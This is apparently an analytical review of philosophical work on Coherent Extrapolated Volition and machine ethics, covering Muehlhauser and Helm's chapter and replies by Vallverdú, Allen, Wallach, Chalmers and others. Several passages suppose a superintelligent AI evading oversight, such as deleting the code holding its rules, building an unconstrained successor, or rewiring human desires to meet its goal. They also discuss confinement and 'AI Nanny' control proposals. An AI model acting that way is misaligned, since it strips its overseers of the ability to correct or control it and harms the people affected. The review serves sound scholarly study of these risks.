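Negative utilitarianism, which aims to minimise suffering, fails faster. A superoptimizer with that goal would probably find a way to kill everyone painlessly, because that would end human suffering.

Satisfying people's desires looks more promising, since it lets them decide what is good for them. But the machine can satisfy a desire by changing either the world or the desire. Muehlhauser and Helm argued that it might change the desires, because individual people have incoherent preferences, which no possible world could satisfy, and because different people's desires conflict. The machine could remove both problems by rewiring everyone to want nothing except to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm quoted the philosopher David Chalmers's warning about an AI that fulfils our values "by changing our values".

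The warning also matters for CEV, because Muehlhauser and Helm went on to recommend a theory in the same family. Tarleton's proposal to extrapolate once and then act would guard against this danger, but they do not discuss the proposal in the chapter.

Rules are no better, because they can conflict or leave gaps. Even a single rule, such as never harming humans, is impossible to follow when every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone. Muehlhauser and Helm then argued that if designers put the rules outside the machine's goals, the machine will treat them as obstacles. It could delete the code that contains them or build a second machine without them, and the designers would have to out-think a superoptimizer to prevent this. If designers put the rules inside its goals, the machine has no reason to evade them, but someone has to define "harm" and "human". Defining harm as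 pain in the nervous system, for instance, raises all the same problems as pleasure.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher with a chapter in Eden and colleagues' volume, also thought it much better to build systems that want to obey their constraints than to confine them. He was more hopeful about the early stages, and proposed using deliberately limited systems, formally proven safe, to help design more powerful ones. Muehlhauser and Helm did not consider such a gradual approach. Their test gives the machine full power from the start, so any flaw in its goal is fatal.

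### Learning from cases, and the story of the tanks

Muehlhauser and Helm shared the worry of Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton that a program like Guarini's may generalise wrongly from its examples, and added that a superoptimizer would create situations unlike any of those examples. They illustrated wrong generalisation with a story from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. The army trains a neural network to recognise tanks in a forest. It does well, even on photographs it was not trained on, but fails on a new set. Someone notices that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network has learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

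Yudkowsky used the same story in his chapter for Eden and colleagues, but warned in a footnote that it "may be apocryphal", because he could not find a first-hand report. In his version, the tanks were photographed on cloudy days. The book therefore contains two versions of the story with opposite weather, as one would expect of a legend. Yudkowsky added that this type of failure is a real concern for anyone who builds neural networks, so the general point does not depend on whether the story is true.

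Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that "goal system designs must be explicit to be safe". This is awkward, because they had just shown over several pages how explicit goals go wrong. Together, the two criticisms leave a designer with little except an explicit procedure for finding out what people value. The chapter reaches this conclusion by elimination, but the elimination is incomplete. They named thirteen further theories that they had no space to examine, including virtue ethics, contractarianism and the theory of basic duties behind MedEthEx, and invited readers to test them.

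### Do people know what they want?

Muehlhauser and Helm argued from psychology that people can't simply look inward and report their values, so designers can't get those values just by asking. Their main evidence was an experiment with 120 participants, which Johansson, Hall and colleagues reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). Each participant looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph as if it were the chosen one, then asked why the participant had preferred it.

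Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. When Johansson and colleagues included what participants said in interviews afterwards, the figure was still no higher than 26 per cent. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but they did no better when the two faces were very different. Raters who did not know which explanations were for swapped photographs found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. Some explanations were plainly invented. One participant who had picked a blonde woman gave dark hair as the reason. Of those who noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed that they would have spotted such a swap.

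Muehlhauser and Helm misreported some details of the study by Johansson and colleagues. They described the participants as male, although 70 of the 120 were women. They also gave "I like her smile" as a reason invented by someone who had originally chosen a solemn face. The main text of the study gives the opposite example, in which a participant holding the solemn photograph explained the choice by saying that the woman had smiled. This was true of the face originally chosen, and Johansson and colleagues considered the explanation unquestionably truthful.

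Later work raises a more serious doubt, because people may notice a swap and keep quiet. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) used a computerised version with 32 participants in Singapore. They reported 16.9 per cent of swaps at once, close to the original rate, but 75 per cent of them had mentioned the swaps by the time the experimenters asked a general question about problems with the task. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) has a similar gap among adolescents, whose reporting rose from about 10 per cent at the time to more than half afterwards.

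Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this directly with 64 participants, who made their choices on a computer while a camera measured their pupils. Pupils widen with surprise, and they widened after both reported and unreported swaps. When participants later had to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet, they correctly identified about two thirds of the swaps they had not reported. Ten people in the first experiment had never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

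That two-thirds figure comes mostly from colour photographs of varied scenes. With black-and-white faces, the closest match to the 2005 experiment, participants later identified only 20 of 68 unreported swaps. Grassi and colleagues also acknowledged that their results may not fully apply to card tricks, where people may keep quiet for different reasons. These results don't overturn the original finding, but some of its participants probably noticed the swap and were too polite to say so. Those who truly missed it had only lost track of a mild preference between two strangers. People would probably be harder to fool about strong attachments, such as love for their children.

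The chapter's other case is a patient whose brain hemispheres had been disconnected. Researchers showed the word "walk" to his right hemisphere, and he got up and walked away. When they asked why, he answered with his left hemisphere, which had not seen the word, that he wanted a drink from the fridge. Muehlhauser and Helm took this as evidence of an "interpreter" in the brain that makes up reasons for what a person does. The case shows that brains can invent reasons, but not how often they do, because the patient's left hemisphere had no access to the real cause and most people's hemispheres are connected.

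### Smells, clean hands and moral judgement

Muehlhauser and Helm extended the argument from ordinary desires to moral values. They cited evidence that reasoning from moral rules, which Kant thought rational, is largely emotional and may often serve to justify judgements people have already made. They also wrote that the smell of fresh bread, a trace of fart spray too faint to notice consciously, and whether people feel clean all significantly shift moral judgements.

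These last claims now look weak. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015), Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 50 studies in which experimenters disgusted people with something irrelevant before or during a moral judgement. On average, disgust made judgements only slightly harsher, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect was largest for tastes and smells, but overall it disappeared when Landy and Goodwin corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The cleanliness study that Muehlhauser and Helm cited had found that feeling clean makes people judge more harshly. Another team had reported that it makes them more lenient, but David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan failed to reproduce the finding of leniency in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* (2014). The study behind the bread claim, as its title makes clear, was about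 pleasant smells and how well people work and how readily they help, not how they judge.

The conclusion that values are hard to specify can still stand, because the failures of the moral theories support it independently. There is now less support for the stronger claim that people know their own desires only as they know other people's, by inference and with frequent mistakes.

### Two systems for valuing things

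Muehlhauser and Helm used neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, to argue that values hidden from introspection are also complex. Neuroscientists had found neurons in primates whose firing rates encode how much the animal expects to value each available action. The brain then chooses the action with the highest value or, in some situations, the first one to pass a threshold.

At least two systems contribute to these values. The model-free system works by habit, raising the value of actions that led to a reward in the past. The model-based system values actions by predicting their results. If a woman's favourite bakery moves across town, her model-free system still places a high value on walking to the old address, while her model-based system values that walk only if it predicts she will find bread there. Muehlhauser and Helm added that the brain usually measures value against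 a reference point that changes, for example with where a person is looking or whether they think they own the item.

Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that human values, as the brain encodes them, are "dynamic, complex, and difficult to specify". This is probably true, but a complicated mechanism does not prove a complicated aim, since a chess computer has millions of parts and is built only to win. People would miss many things in a universe of tiny blissful minds, and that is better evidence that human aims are complex.

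### Six advantages of extrapolation

Muehlhauser and Helm proposed improving these tangled values before copying them into a machine. They began with second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Mary, for example, wants cake but wishes she didn't. Anthony, a sociopath, reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help others. Ryan no longer desires his wife after a brain injury, but wishes he did. They suggested that a machine should perhaps serve the values people would have if they knew more, had more of the desires they want to have, and had come by those desires in ways they approve of.

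Muehlhauser and Helm treated CEV as an ideal preference theory. They cited the philosophers Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and David Lewis for the general approach, then quoted Yudkowsky's definition of CEV as a version already proposed for machines. This connection gave CEV a place in academic philosophy, but also academic critics such as David Sobel, whose papers they cited without discussing his objections.

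Muehlhauser and Helm listed six advantages of the approach. It can use what a person would want after reaching reflective equilibrium, rather than what they happen to want now. It allows moral progress, which would stop if a fixed set of values were programmed in. It may resolve contradictions in a person's preferences, since people who notice a contradiction sometimes change their minds. It may make values simpler by removing accidents of evolution and culture. As an example, Muehlhauser and Helm wondered whether they would still demand regular ice cream if they could choose their own preferences. Values that are simpler, more consistent and more representative would also suit a machine's goal system better. Finally, different people's values may converge to some degree.

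Muehlhauser and Helm's example of convergence is Johnny, who wants to worship Jesus, and Abir, who wants to worship Allah. If both learn that neither exists, their desires may move closer together. The example assumes that neither exists, which billions of people dispute. It also shows only that two people may lose desires that set them apart, not that they would then want the same things. Johnny and Abir could still disagree about marriage, punishment or the education of children after losing their faith.

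### Would extrapolated values be simpler?

Muehlhauser and Helm spend most of the chapter arguing that human values are too complex to write down, so it would help greatly if extrapolated values were simpler. They suggest that these might be, but offer little support beyond an example about ice cream. Reflection surely removes some desires, especially those that rest on a mistake, but it also adds others. Someone who learns how pigs live on a factory farm may acquire a new concern. Removing a contradiction can also make a person's values more complex, as when a man who prizes both honesty and kindness finds that they conflict and works out a list of exceptions. And many people would keep their love of ice cream even after learning that it is an accident of evolution.

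This is also in some tension with Yudkowsky's objection to ten commandments, because a procedure that simplifies people's values could leave out the same things that such a list does.

Simplicity would also help less than it seems to. Write V for people's present values, F for the facts they don't know and E for the extrapolation procedure. The extrapolated values are then

V* = E(V, F).

Extrapolated values (V*) might be simple enough to fit on a page, but calculating them requires current human values (V), which people cannot specify. Muehlhauser and Helm conceded that extrapolation "does not resolve the problem of specifying intractably complex current human values". A machine might learn V by studying people, as in Tarleton's meta-level approach, so that designers would only have to specify the extrapolation process (E). This would be just as useful if V* were complicated.

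The chapter's closing questions were mostly about extrapolation. Muehlhauser and Helm asked which extrapolation procedure designers should use and why, and thought the clause about having "grown up farther together" especially vulnerable. They asked whether anyone can extract a coherent set of values from a human brain, whether extrapolating it would lead to a single final set, whose values should count, and how far those values would converge. They also asked whether a computer could carry out the calculation, and whether it could do so without unacceptable harm, presumably because a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might suffer. The remaining questions were how to build the result into a machine, whether the machine would keep it while improving itself, and how much damage an imperfect extrapolation would do. They did not try to answer these questions, and left them to neuroscientists,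 philosophers, mathematicians, economists and decision theorists.

### The hidden utility function

The published chapter ends with a concrete proposal about how to measure V. One reader of Muehlhauser's draft had complained that it "just ends" after spending a long time on the problem and very little on solutions.

Economists try to infer a person's utility function from their choices, but people choose inconsistently. For instance, they may change their minds when the same options are described differently. In 2004, Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen published algorithms that could learn a utility function from such behaviour by treating the inconsistencies as random errors. Muehlhauser and Helm suggested that the errors are not random. A person's model-based system might have a consistent utility function that their choices obscure because the model-free system interferes. Researchers who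 could predict when habit overrules deliberation could subtract its influence and infer that utility function.

The chapter gives no formula, but a simple one shows how this might work. Let the value that guides a choice be a weighted average,

value = w × (model-based value) + (1 − w) × (model-free value),

where w is higher when a person is thinking carefully. Suppose that a man's model-based system gives tea 6 and coffee 4, while habit gives tea 2 and coffee 8. When he is tired and w is 0.7, tea scores 4.8 and coffee 5.2, so he drinks coffee. When he is alert and w is 0.9, tea scores 5.6 and coffee 4.4, so he drinks tea. An economist who sees only the drinks will find him inconsistent. A neuroscientist who could also measure w and the strength of his habit might work out that he has preferred tea all along.

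Muehlhauser and Helm said only that this "may be" how people work, and the idea has the merit that researchers could test it. In a footnote, they hoped that such measurements would make it easier to combine different people's preferences. But their own evidence counts against a stable hidden function. If the brain values a mug more highly because its owner thinks of it as his, some of the inconsistency may lie in the values themselves, and removing habit would not remove it.

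Muehlhauser and Helm also assumed that people would, on reflection, side with their model-based system because the other is "blind" and "stupid" by comparison. But the two systems differ in how they calculate, and a careful calculation can serve a bad end. Someone who spends months planning a murder is using the model-based system, while someone who helps a stranger up without thinking may be acting from habit, and may well be glad of it afterwards. Relying only on the model-based system would not solve the case of Yudkowsky's Fred, who wants to kill Steve out of hatred, because Fred could use that system to plan the killing.

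## Replies from philosophers outside the Singularity Institute

Eden and colleagues followed most chapters of their volume with short replies, 21 in all. Three of these concern chapters about the goals of superintelligent machines. Jordi Vallverdú answered Muehlhauser and Helm in one page, Colin Allen answered Yudkowsky in two, and Allen and Wendell Wallach answered Omohundro in three. None of the three replies mentions CEV. Vallverdú's omission is surprising because the chapter he was answering quotes Yudkowsky's definition of CEV and recommends theories of that kind.

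### Vallverdú on true values

Vallverdú complained that Muehlhauser and Helm had disregarded the lack of evidence for any universal foundation of ethics. He imagined an expert system that would derive ethics from first principles, much as Russell and Whitehead had tried to derive mathematics from logic. He expected it to fail, because every community has its own moral code, the codes start from different basic concepts, and no one can choose between those concepts by reason. In his view, ethics rests on "the shifting sands of prejudices and opinions". He thought people might still agree on a minimal set of rules, describe statistically what they have in common, or invent a new ethics for machines, but they could never discover the true values.

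Muehlhauser and Helm considered making a machine "want what we want". They had not set out to discover moral truths, and people want things whether or not any values are true. Their reference list includes J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong*, a classic argument that objective values don't exist. Yudkowsky had likewise denied that humanity's combined volition has any moral authority. A machine running CEV would make predictions about people, which could be accurate even if there were no moral truths. Someone who thinks that ethics is only opinion also has a reason to like CEV, since everyone's opinions go into it.

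Vallverdú's claim that reason cannot settle moral disagreements is a more serious objection. Suppose one community buries its dead and another burns them. If the first community avoids burning because it believes that corpses feel pain, more knowledge could end the disagreement. If it simply finds burning disrespectful, no fact about corpses will change its mind, and the extrapolated members of the two communities will still disagree. They may tolerate each other's funerals, but probably not each other's treatment of children or unbelievers. If most moral disagreements are like this, a machine running CEV would have little to act on.

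Vallverdú pointed to the variety of existing moral codes but gave no evidence of how much of it would survive reflection. In his own chapter of the volume, Yudkowsky argued that humans share a common psychology. A complex biological adaptation needs many genes. If it needs ten and each is present in half the population, only (1/2)¹⁰ of people, or 1 in 1,024, will have all ten, so natural selection can build complex adaptations only from genes that nearly everyone already has. He added that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions.

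Yudkowsky used this to explain why people wrongly expect machines to resemble them, and he did not apply it to moral agreement. It would help CEV only a little, because two people with the same capacity for disgust can be disgusted by different foods.

A relativist could also ask whose idea of improvement CEV uses. Yudkowsky assumed that people would trust a version of themselves who knew more and thought faster. Someone brought up to trust elders or scripture above private reflection might regard that version as corrupted. This objection is harder to answer than the one about true values because it applies to the definition of CEV. Vallverdú didn't make it, perhaps because he was thinking of machines that discover moral principles rather than predict wishes.

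### A different body, a different ethics

Vallverdú also thought that Muehlhauser and Helm had overlooked embodiment. He argued that a creature feels the world from its body, which limits what it can do and even what it can wish to do. He held that nobody can decide whether to have feelings, and that emotions are essential to any rational being. He concluded that a superoptimizer with a different body and mind would have different emotions and its own ethics, which people could not foresee.

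Muehlhauser and Helm could accept much of this, because they too expected a superoptimizer to lack human values unless someone supplied them. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the cover illustrators of old science fiction magazines, who sometimes drew a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress without asking why a giant insect would find her attractive.

The disagreement is about whether designers can give a machine without a human body goals that serve humans. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox argued in another chapter of Eden and colleagues' volume that designers can, because many mental architectures can serve the same goal, and each can serve other goals too. They granted that human thought depends heavily on the body, as when people speak of "wading through" a difficult book. But they thought a machine could spread its senses and its means of acting over many places, or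 replace them, without needing a body at the centre of its thinking. Fox was affiliated with the Singularity Institute, so this is not an outside opinion, but it is plausible, because a machine doesn't have to feel hunger to predict that people will want food.

Such a machine might still develop its own ethics later by rewriting its goals. Yudkowsky answered that being able to change one's motives is not a reason to change them. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people stay alive. By the same reasoning, a machine might have reason to keep its goals. Keeping them through thousands of rewrites is a separate technical problem, for which he suggested something like the formal proofs engineers use to check computer chips.

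In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that machines more intelligent than people might design still more intelligent successors. The Journal of Consciousness Studies later printed 26 commentaries on the article. One commentator, Francis Heylighen, feared that AI would leave out embodiment. Chalmers replied in a second article, also called *The Singularity* (2012), that if intelligence needs a body or a culture, designers can build them in. They could put the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its surroundings.

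Chalmers was writing about intelligence, but his answer shows how embodiment could make it hard for CEV to model people. If much of what people value depends on getting hungry, tired and old, a model that leaves out their bodies may not predict any actual person's wishes. Including the body would take a lot of work. Chalmers guessed that by 2100 scientists would be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well. He allowed another century for the brain's remaining structure and another for embodiment and surroundings, and called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". A superintelligence might need far less time, but it would still have to decide whether a preference that comes from tiredness is part of a person's volition or a mistake that extrapolation should remove.

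### Allen on "Friendly Artificial Intelligence"

Yudkowsky's chapter in Eden and colleagues, "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", is mostly about mistakes people make when they think about AI, and neither its text nor its reference list mentions CEV. One such mistake is the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy", the assumption that the future will be full of city-sized cheesecakes because a superintelligence could build them, which ignores whether it would have a motive to do so.

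Yudkowsky preferred to think of an AI as an optimization process, a system that steers the future towards a small target. A passenger being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns but can predict the destination. Designers must choose a powerful process whose target is good, and Yudkowsky distinguished two ways they could fail. In a technical failure, the code does not do what its programmers think it does, as in the story of the tanks. In a philosophical failure, the code does what they intended, but they intended the wrong thing.

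Yudkowsky's example of a philosophical failure is an AI that programmers build to establish communism because they expect communism to make people happy. That prediction could be false, but the AI would have to carry on regardless because its programmers had fixed the means instead of the end. He contrasted this with programmers who believed that the Sun orbits the Earth. If they understood inference well enough, their AI could discover the truth for itself. This is close to his 2004 argument against writing a list of moral principles into a machine. But he doesn't say in the chapter which end the programmers should choose, or mention that he had proposed one eight years earlier.

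Allen found the warnings sound but useless, and compared them to the stockbroker's advice to "buy low, sell high". He remembered hearing the story of the tanks more than 25 years before, and if its moral was to distrust one way of training neural networks, it was not new. He wrote that engineers, besides setting a target, choose a platform, usually one inherited from earlier work, and improve it through cycles of testing. He asked where someone who hoped to program a Friendly AI should begin.

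CEV would have met only part of this complaint, because it would have given Allen a target but no way to build the machine. Some of the testing he had in mind might still be possible. A program could predict what a person would think after a month of reading about a subject, and the person could then do the reading. Researchers could use the result to judge how well extrapolation works over a short "distance", as Yudkowsky called it. They could not check a prediction about what humanity would want after centuries of growth, and a method that works for a month of reading might fail there.

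Allen also called it "facile" to say that programmers need only know probability theory to build an AI that discovers the orbits of the planets. This was a little unfair, because Yudkowsky's point was that such programmers would not need to know Newtonian mechanics. But Allen then asked a good question, which was whether probability theory, if it is enough to discover orbits, is also enough to discover how to make a "nice" AI. It is not obvious what observation could correct a goal in the way that observations can correct a belief about a planet. CEV is a possible answer, because it replaces the question of what to aim at with a question about what people would want under certain conditions. Evidence bears on that question, though not on the designers' choice of conditions.

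Allen also complained that Yudkowsky cited nothing more recent than 2004. Many books and articles had appeared since then, some with quite specific designs for well-behaved autonomous systems, and Allen wanted to know whether Yudkowsky thought any of them were on the right track. Allen had a stake in the matter because he had co-written *Moral Machines*. He was right about the dates in Yudkowsky's chapter, but others at the institute, Muehlhauser and Helm, cited *Moral Machines* and a good deal of other recent work.

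Finally, Allen objected to Yudkowsky asking readers to "flash forward" to a time when the AI is superhumanly intelligent. Yudkowsky needed some such jump because he was arguing that goals which work during development may fail once the machine is much more powerful. The AI in his smiley-face example would behave well for as long as it could produce smiles only by helping people. But the argument depends on how fast the machine grows, because if it grows slowly, its programmers may notice the fault and correct it. The chapter gives no reason to think that it would grow too fast for this, although Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon discussed the evidence for such an intelligence explosion elsewhere in the volume.

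Allen added that the dangers depend on how superhuman AI is developed. A machine that reasons explicitly from principles may fail differently from one that learns from experience, and an AI that grew out of self-driving cars may bring different risks from one that grew out of military robots. The 2004 essay starts with programmers who are free to choose a goal for humanity. Military robots would already have owners and goals, and someone would have to persuade the owners to give up those goals.

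### Allen and Wallach on rational machines

Omohundro had argued that competition pushes creatures and machines towards full rationality, meaning that they choose whatever action best serves their goals. He also argued that rational machines will behave antisocially unless people design them very carefully. Muehlhauser and Helm's superoptimizer is much the same kind of machine. Allen and Wallach doubted that this picture had much to do with real intelligence.

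Allen and Wallach first questioned the claim that computers will soon match the power of the human brain. They wrote that nobody knows what that power is, or even how to calculate it for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. (They called it a flatworm, but it is a roundworm.) Its genome encodes at least 80 potassium channels, 90 ion channels controlled by neurotransmitters, 50 peptide receptors and up to 1,000 receptors whose function is unknown. They also argued that putting enough computing power together doesn't produce intelligence. IBM's Watson could do many things that a squirrel can't, but they pointed out that a tractor can too, and they thought Watson lacked the squirrel's basic ability to adapt.

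Allen and Wallach next criticised the idea of the rational agent. They thought Omohundro had revived *Homo economicus*, the selfish maximiser of twentieth-century economics, and noted that his economics textbook dated from 1995. Cooperation is common in nature, even among bacteria, and biologists have several models of how it evolves. Omohundro had imagined a chess-playing robot that would behave "like a human sociopath fixated on chess". Allen and Wallach used Yudkowsky's cheesecake example to argue that Omohundro assumed the robot would do something merely because it could.

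The charge doesn't quite fit, because Omohundro gave his robot a motive, namely to play good chess. Allen and Wallach had a stronger point when they asked whether antisocial behaviour would be the best way for the robot to achieve its goal. It might do better by cooperating with the people who can switch it off. That answer is less reassuring about a machine nobody can switch off, which is the kind Yudkowsky proposed CEV for. We can't infer much about such a machine from evidence about bacteria and squirrels, since natural selection has never produced a creature without rivals.

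Allen and Wallach agreed with Omohundro that machines need careful design, but wanted designers to start from "the real, embodied forms of moral agency that evolution has provided". They suggested that organisms are often smart because they use simple rules of thumb suited to their usual surroundings. If human morality also works this way, extrapolation might damage it. Someone who keeps promises out of habit, without weighing each one, may be more trustworthy for it. A version of that person who thought much faster could weigh every promise and might find good reasons to break some. CEV's clause about being more the people we wish to be could protect the habit if people, on reflection, still wished to have it.

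### Chalmers on what machines should value

Among the philosophers who discussed superintelligence in these years, Chalmers was probably the best placed to discuss CEV. He had first seen the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997, and he thanked the institute's Carl Shulman for comments on the 2010 article. But his discussion of machines' values does not mention CEV. He referred readers who wanted more detail to *Creating Friendly AI*, an older document from the institute, and his bibliography lists four works by Yudkowsky but not the 2004 essay.

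A LessWrong summary, *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, repeats Chalmers's point that designers might program values directly into a machine and adds a reference to the essay on CEV, which obscures the fact that Chalmers did not cite it. The reference fits poorly, because Yudkowsky proposed CEV as an alternative to writing values down. The summary predicts that people who write about the singularity will be pleased to have a peer-reviewed article by a leading philosopher to cite. They could cite the article as an example of a philosopher taking the singularity seriously, but not as a discussion of CEV.

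Chalmers came close to CEV when he described two ways of getting a machine to value what people value. It could value the things themselves, such as peace, justice and scientific progress, or it could value the fulfilment of human values, whatever they are. He thought the first kind of machine might compete with people for the things they value, and the second might change people's values, as in the warning that Muehlhauser and Helm quoted. The second design resembles CEV without extrapolation, because it serves people's existing values.

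Chalmers also saw why someone might want extrapolation. If the first superhuman AI is a copy or an enhancement of a human mind, it will probably inherit human values, which are imperfect because "we desire some things that on reflection we would prefer not to desire". Yudkowsky had based CEV on that gap between desire and reflection. Chalmers treated it as a tolerable fault, since "these are at least imperfections that we understand well". Although he did not present this as an argument against CEV, it is one, because an enhanced human with familiar faults may be safer than a machine whose goal depends on a calculation that nobody can check. Familiar faults could still be dangerous in someone with superhuman power, as Yudkowsky's worries about his own judgement suggest.

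Chalmers's advice was otherwise cautious. He thought it optimistic to expect the first superintelligence to come from a design with provably good values, though he considered this an ideal worth aiming for. He recommended building early AI in simulated worlds and giving it a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. This is close to the testing Allen wanted. It would also suit CEV, because people could look for faults in an extrapolation before a powerful machine acted on it.

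#### Would better reasoners agree?

Chalmers asked whether rationality constrains a machine's values, a question that matters just as much for extrapolated people. He contrasted a view he traced to Hume, that a mind can have any values however rational it is, with one he traced to Kant, that some values are more rational than others. If the Kantian view is right and intelligence correlates with rationality, an intelligence explosion might bring "a morality explosion". Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view but was not certain.

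On Kant's view, people who knew more and reasoned better would come to share the more rational values, which is the convergence CEV's supporters hope for. But a superintelligent machine might then reach the same values by itself, making CEV less necessary. If Hume was right, CEV is much more necessary, but there is less reason to expect convergence, which would have to come from what human minds have in common. Chalmers noted that a system might be intelligent without being rational, so even a Kantian could want a safeguard.

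In the comments on *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a reader who had spent a year at the Singularity Institute went further than most Kantians by suggesting that a machine good enough at philosophical reflection would arrive at a universal morality, and that the extrapolated volitions of all evolved beings would cohere, though he gave the idea a low probability. Another reader asked why two species that had evolved under different pressures should want the same things, which is close to Vallverdú's point about bodies.

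In his 2012 response, Chalmers noted how easily people predicting the views of superintelligent beings can attribute their own views to them. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan had suggested that such beings might move beyond philosophical reflection, and he gave them the Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views he himself found most attractive. Chalmers, who thinks that consciousness is something over and above the physical facts, joked that by the same reasoning they would certainly be dualists. Anyone guessing what a wiser humanity would want faces the same temptation, including a programmer who has to judge whether an extrapolation looks right.

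#### The response to the 26 commentaries

Chalmers's response to the commentaries does not mention CEV or any other proposal to extrapolate people's wishes. By his count, nine of the commentators were academic philosophers and eight were AI researchers, but only three commentaries were mainly about how to get a good outcome. Yampolskiy wrote about confining an AI. The economist Robin Hanson wanted people to rely on contracts and law, as older generations do with younger ones. Chalmers replied that much more powerful machines might have little reason to respect human law, so their values would have to fall "within an appropriate range", which he did not specify.

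The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than humans that would stop anyone from building a more powerful one until people understood the risks. Chalmers answered that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time a careful project has a nanny at level n, someone else will probably have an ordinary AI at level n + 1. CEV has the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because its designers would have to solve the problems of extrapolation and aggregation as well as build the AI. They would need a long lead over their rivals or an agreement that everyone should wait.

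### Torrance and Brundage

Steve Torrance used Chalmers's term for superintelligence, "AI++", in *Super-intelligence and (super-)consciousness* (2012), an article in the International Journal of Machine Consciousness. He related superintelligence to research on conscious machines, which is a separate subject from what goals such machines should have.

Consciousness still matters to CEV because a machine might extrapolate people's volition by simulating them. Chalmers thought that a system which reproduces the internal organisation of a human mind would be conscious too, whatever its material. If he was right, a machine that simulated billions of people in full detail would create billions of conscious beings, and deleting them afterwards might be a crime. He wrote that switching off a simulated world with conscious inhabitants would be "a form of genocide", though he saw nothing to stop people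 from slowing it down. A machine could avoid the problem by using rougher models, since people often predict what a friend will want without simulating the friend's brain. But rough models may not be good enough to predict what someone would want after years of reflection.

Miles Brundage's *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), published in the Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence, identified several limits that he considered inherent in the field as a whole. Brundage argued that machine ethics might make good behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of artificial agents and the complexity of the world. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, cited him as one of the field's less optimistic critics. Graff also doubted that machines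 would become fully competent moral agents, but thought they might be competent in restricted areas of public morality.

A superintelligence would have more computing power than the machines of 2014, but CEV would also require much more computation. The designers would not have to decide which moral theory is correct, which avoids one difficulty about the nature of ethics, but any prediction about what billions of people would want could still be wrong.

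Brundage also argued that even a complete technical solution to machine ethics would not ensure good results for society. This applies to CEV, since a team might learn how to extrapolate humanity's wishes perfectly and then fail to persuade its government or investors to let a machine act on them. Even if the team persuaded them, another team might release a machine with a different goal. Yudkowsky's proposal is for the first superintelligence, and it assumes that the people who build that machine will be willing and free to use CEV.

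## Philosophers' objections to ideal advisers, and a 2013 answer

A machine would probably have to extrapolate at least some people individually before it could look for agreement among billions of them. Moral philosophers already knew how hard this is from ideal preference theories, which define a person's good by what a better informed version of that person would want. John Stuart Mill trusted the preference of someone fully acquainted with both of the options being compared, and Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton later developed more careful versions of the idea.

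Two papers in the journal *Ethics* argued against the whole approach. Sobel argued in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) that it is "unworkable", and Connie Rosati's "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" followed six months later. Muehlhauser asked Gwern, a LessWrong writer, to research Sobel's argument, and Gwern published a reconstruction called "Against utilitarianism". Gwern quotes Sobel's complaint that critics had mostly attacked how consequentialists add up the value of different lives and neglected the earlier step of judging how good each life is for the person living it. CEV has the same two steps, and Sobel's objections concern the earlier one.

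### One adviser, many lives

Sobel relied on the claims that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

An invented example shows how these claims work together. Ines is twenty and lives on a remote island whose people know almost nothing about the mainland. If she stays, she will build boats, marry a neighbour and be content, partly because it never occurs to her that she could have lived differently. If she leaves, she will become a cellist in a large city. Her ideal adviser has to say which life is better for her.

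Sobel thought an adviser who only read a complete description of each life would miss something, because experience reveals things that descriptions can't. One LessWrong reader suspected Sobel of the mistake some philosophers see in the story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any, and who supposedly learns something new when she first sees red. Anton Tupa argued in a 2006 dissertation that knowing what something feels like adds little of importance to an evaluation, so an adviser could judge a life without taking up the point of view of the person living it. That is plausible for a broken leg, which Ines can know to avoid without having had one, but less plausible for music if she has never heard any that moved her.

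The adviser could instead live the lives one after another and remember them all. But if it lives the cellist's life first, it will miss the orchestra when it gets to the island, and it will know what lies beyond the horizon. It would learn what the island is like for a retired cellist, which is a life Ines would never live. Starting with the island would solve the problem for this pair of lives. But if Ines could also grow up to be a contented shepherd in another isolated place, the adviser would have to live one sheltered life after the other, and by then it would know too much to experience the second as she would.

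Gwern complained that Sobel and Don Loeb, a philosopher who largely agreed with Sobel, had imagined ideal minds with human weaknesses. This is a fair reply to Loeb's worry that learning enough would take several lifetimes. But it doesn't resolve the case of Ines, because even a mind with unlimited speed and memory can't remember the orchestra and also have the peace of mind of someone who has never heard of one.

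#### Forgetting each life before the next

Sobel thought the most promising version of the ideal adviser was one with amnesia between lives. It would live the island life, forget it, live the cellist's life, and then recover all its memories.

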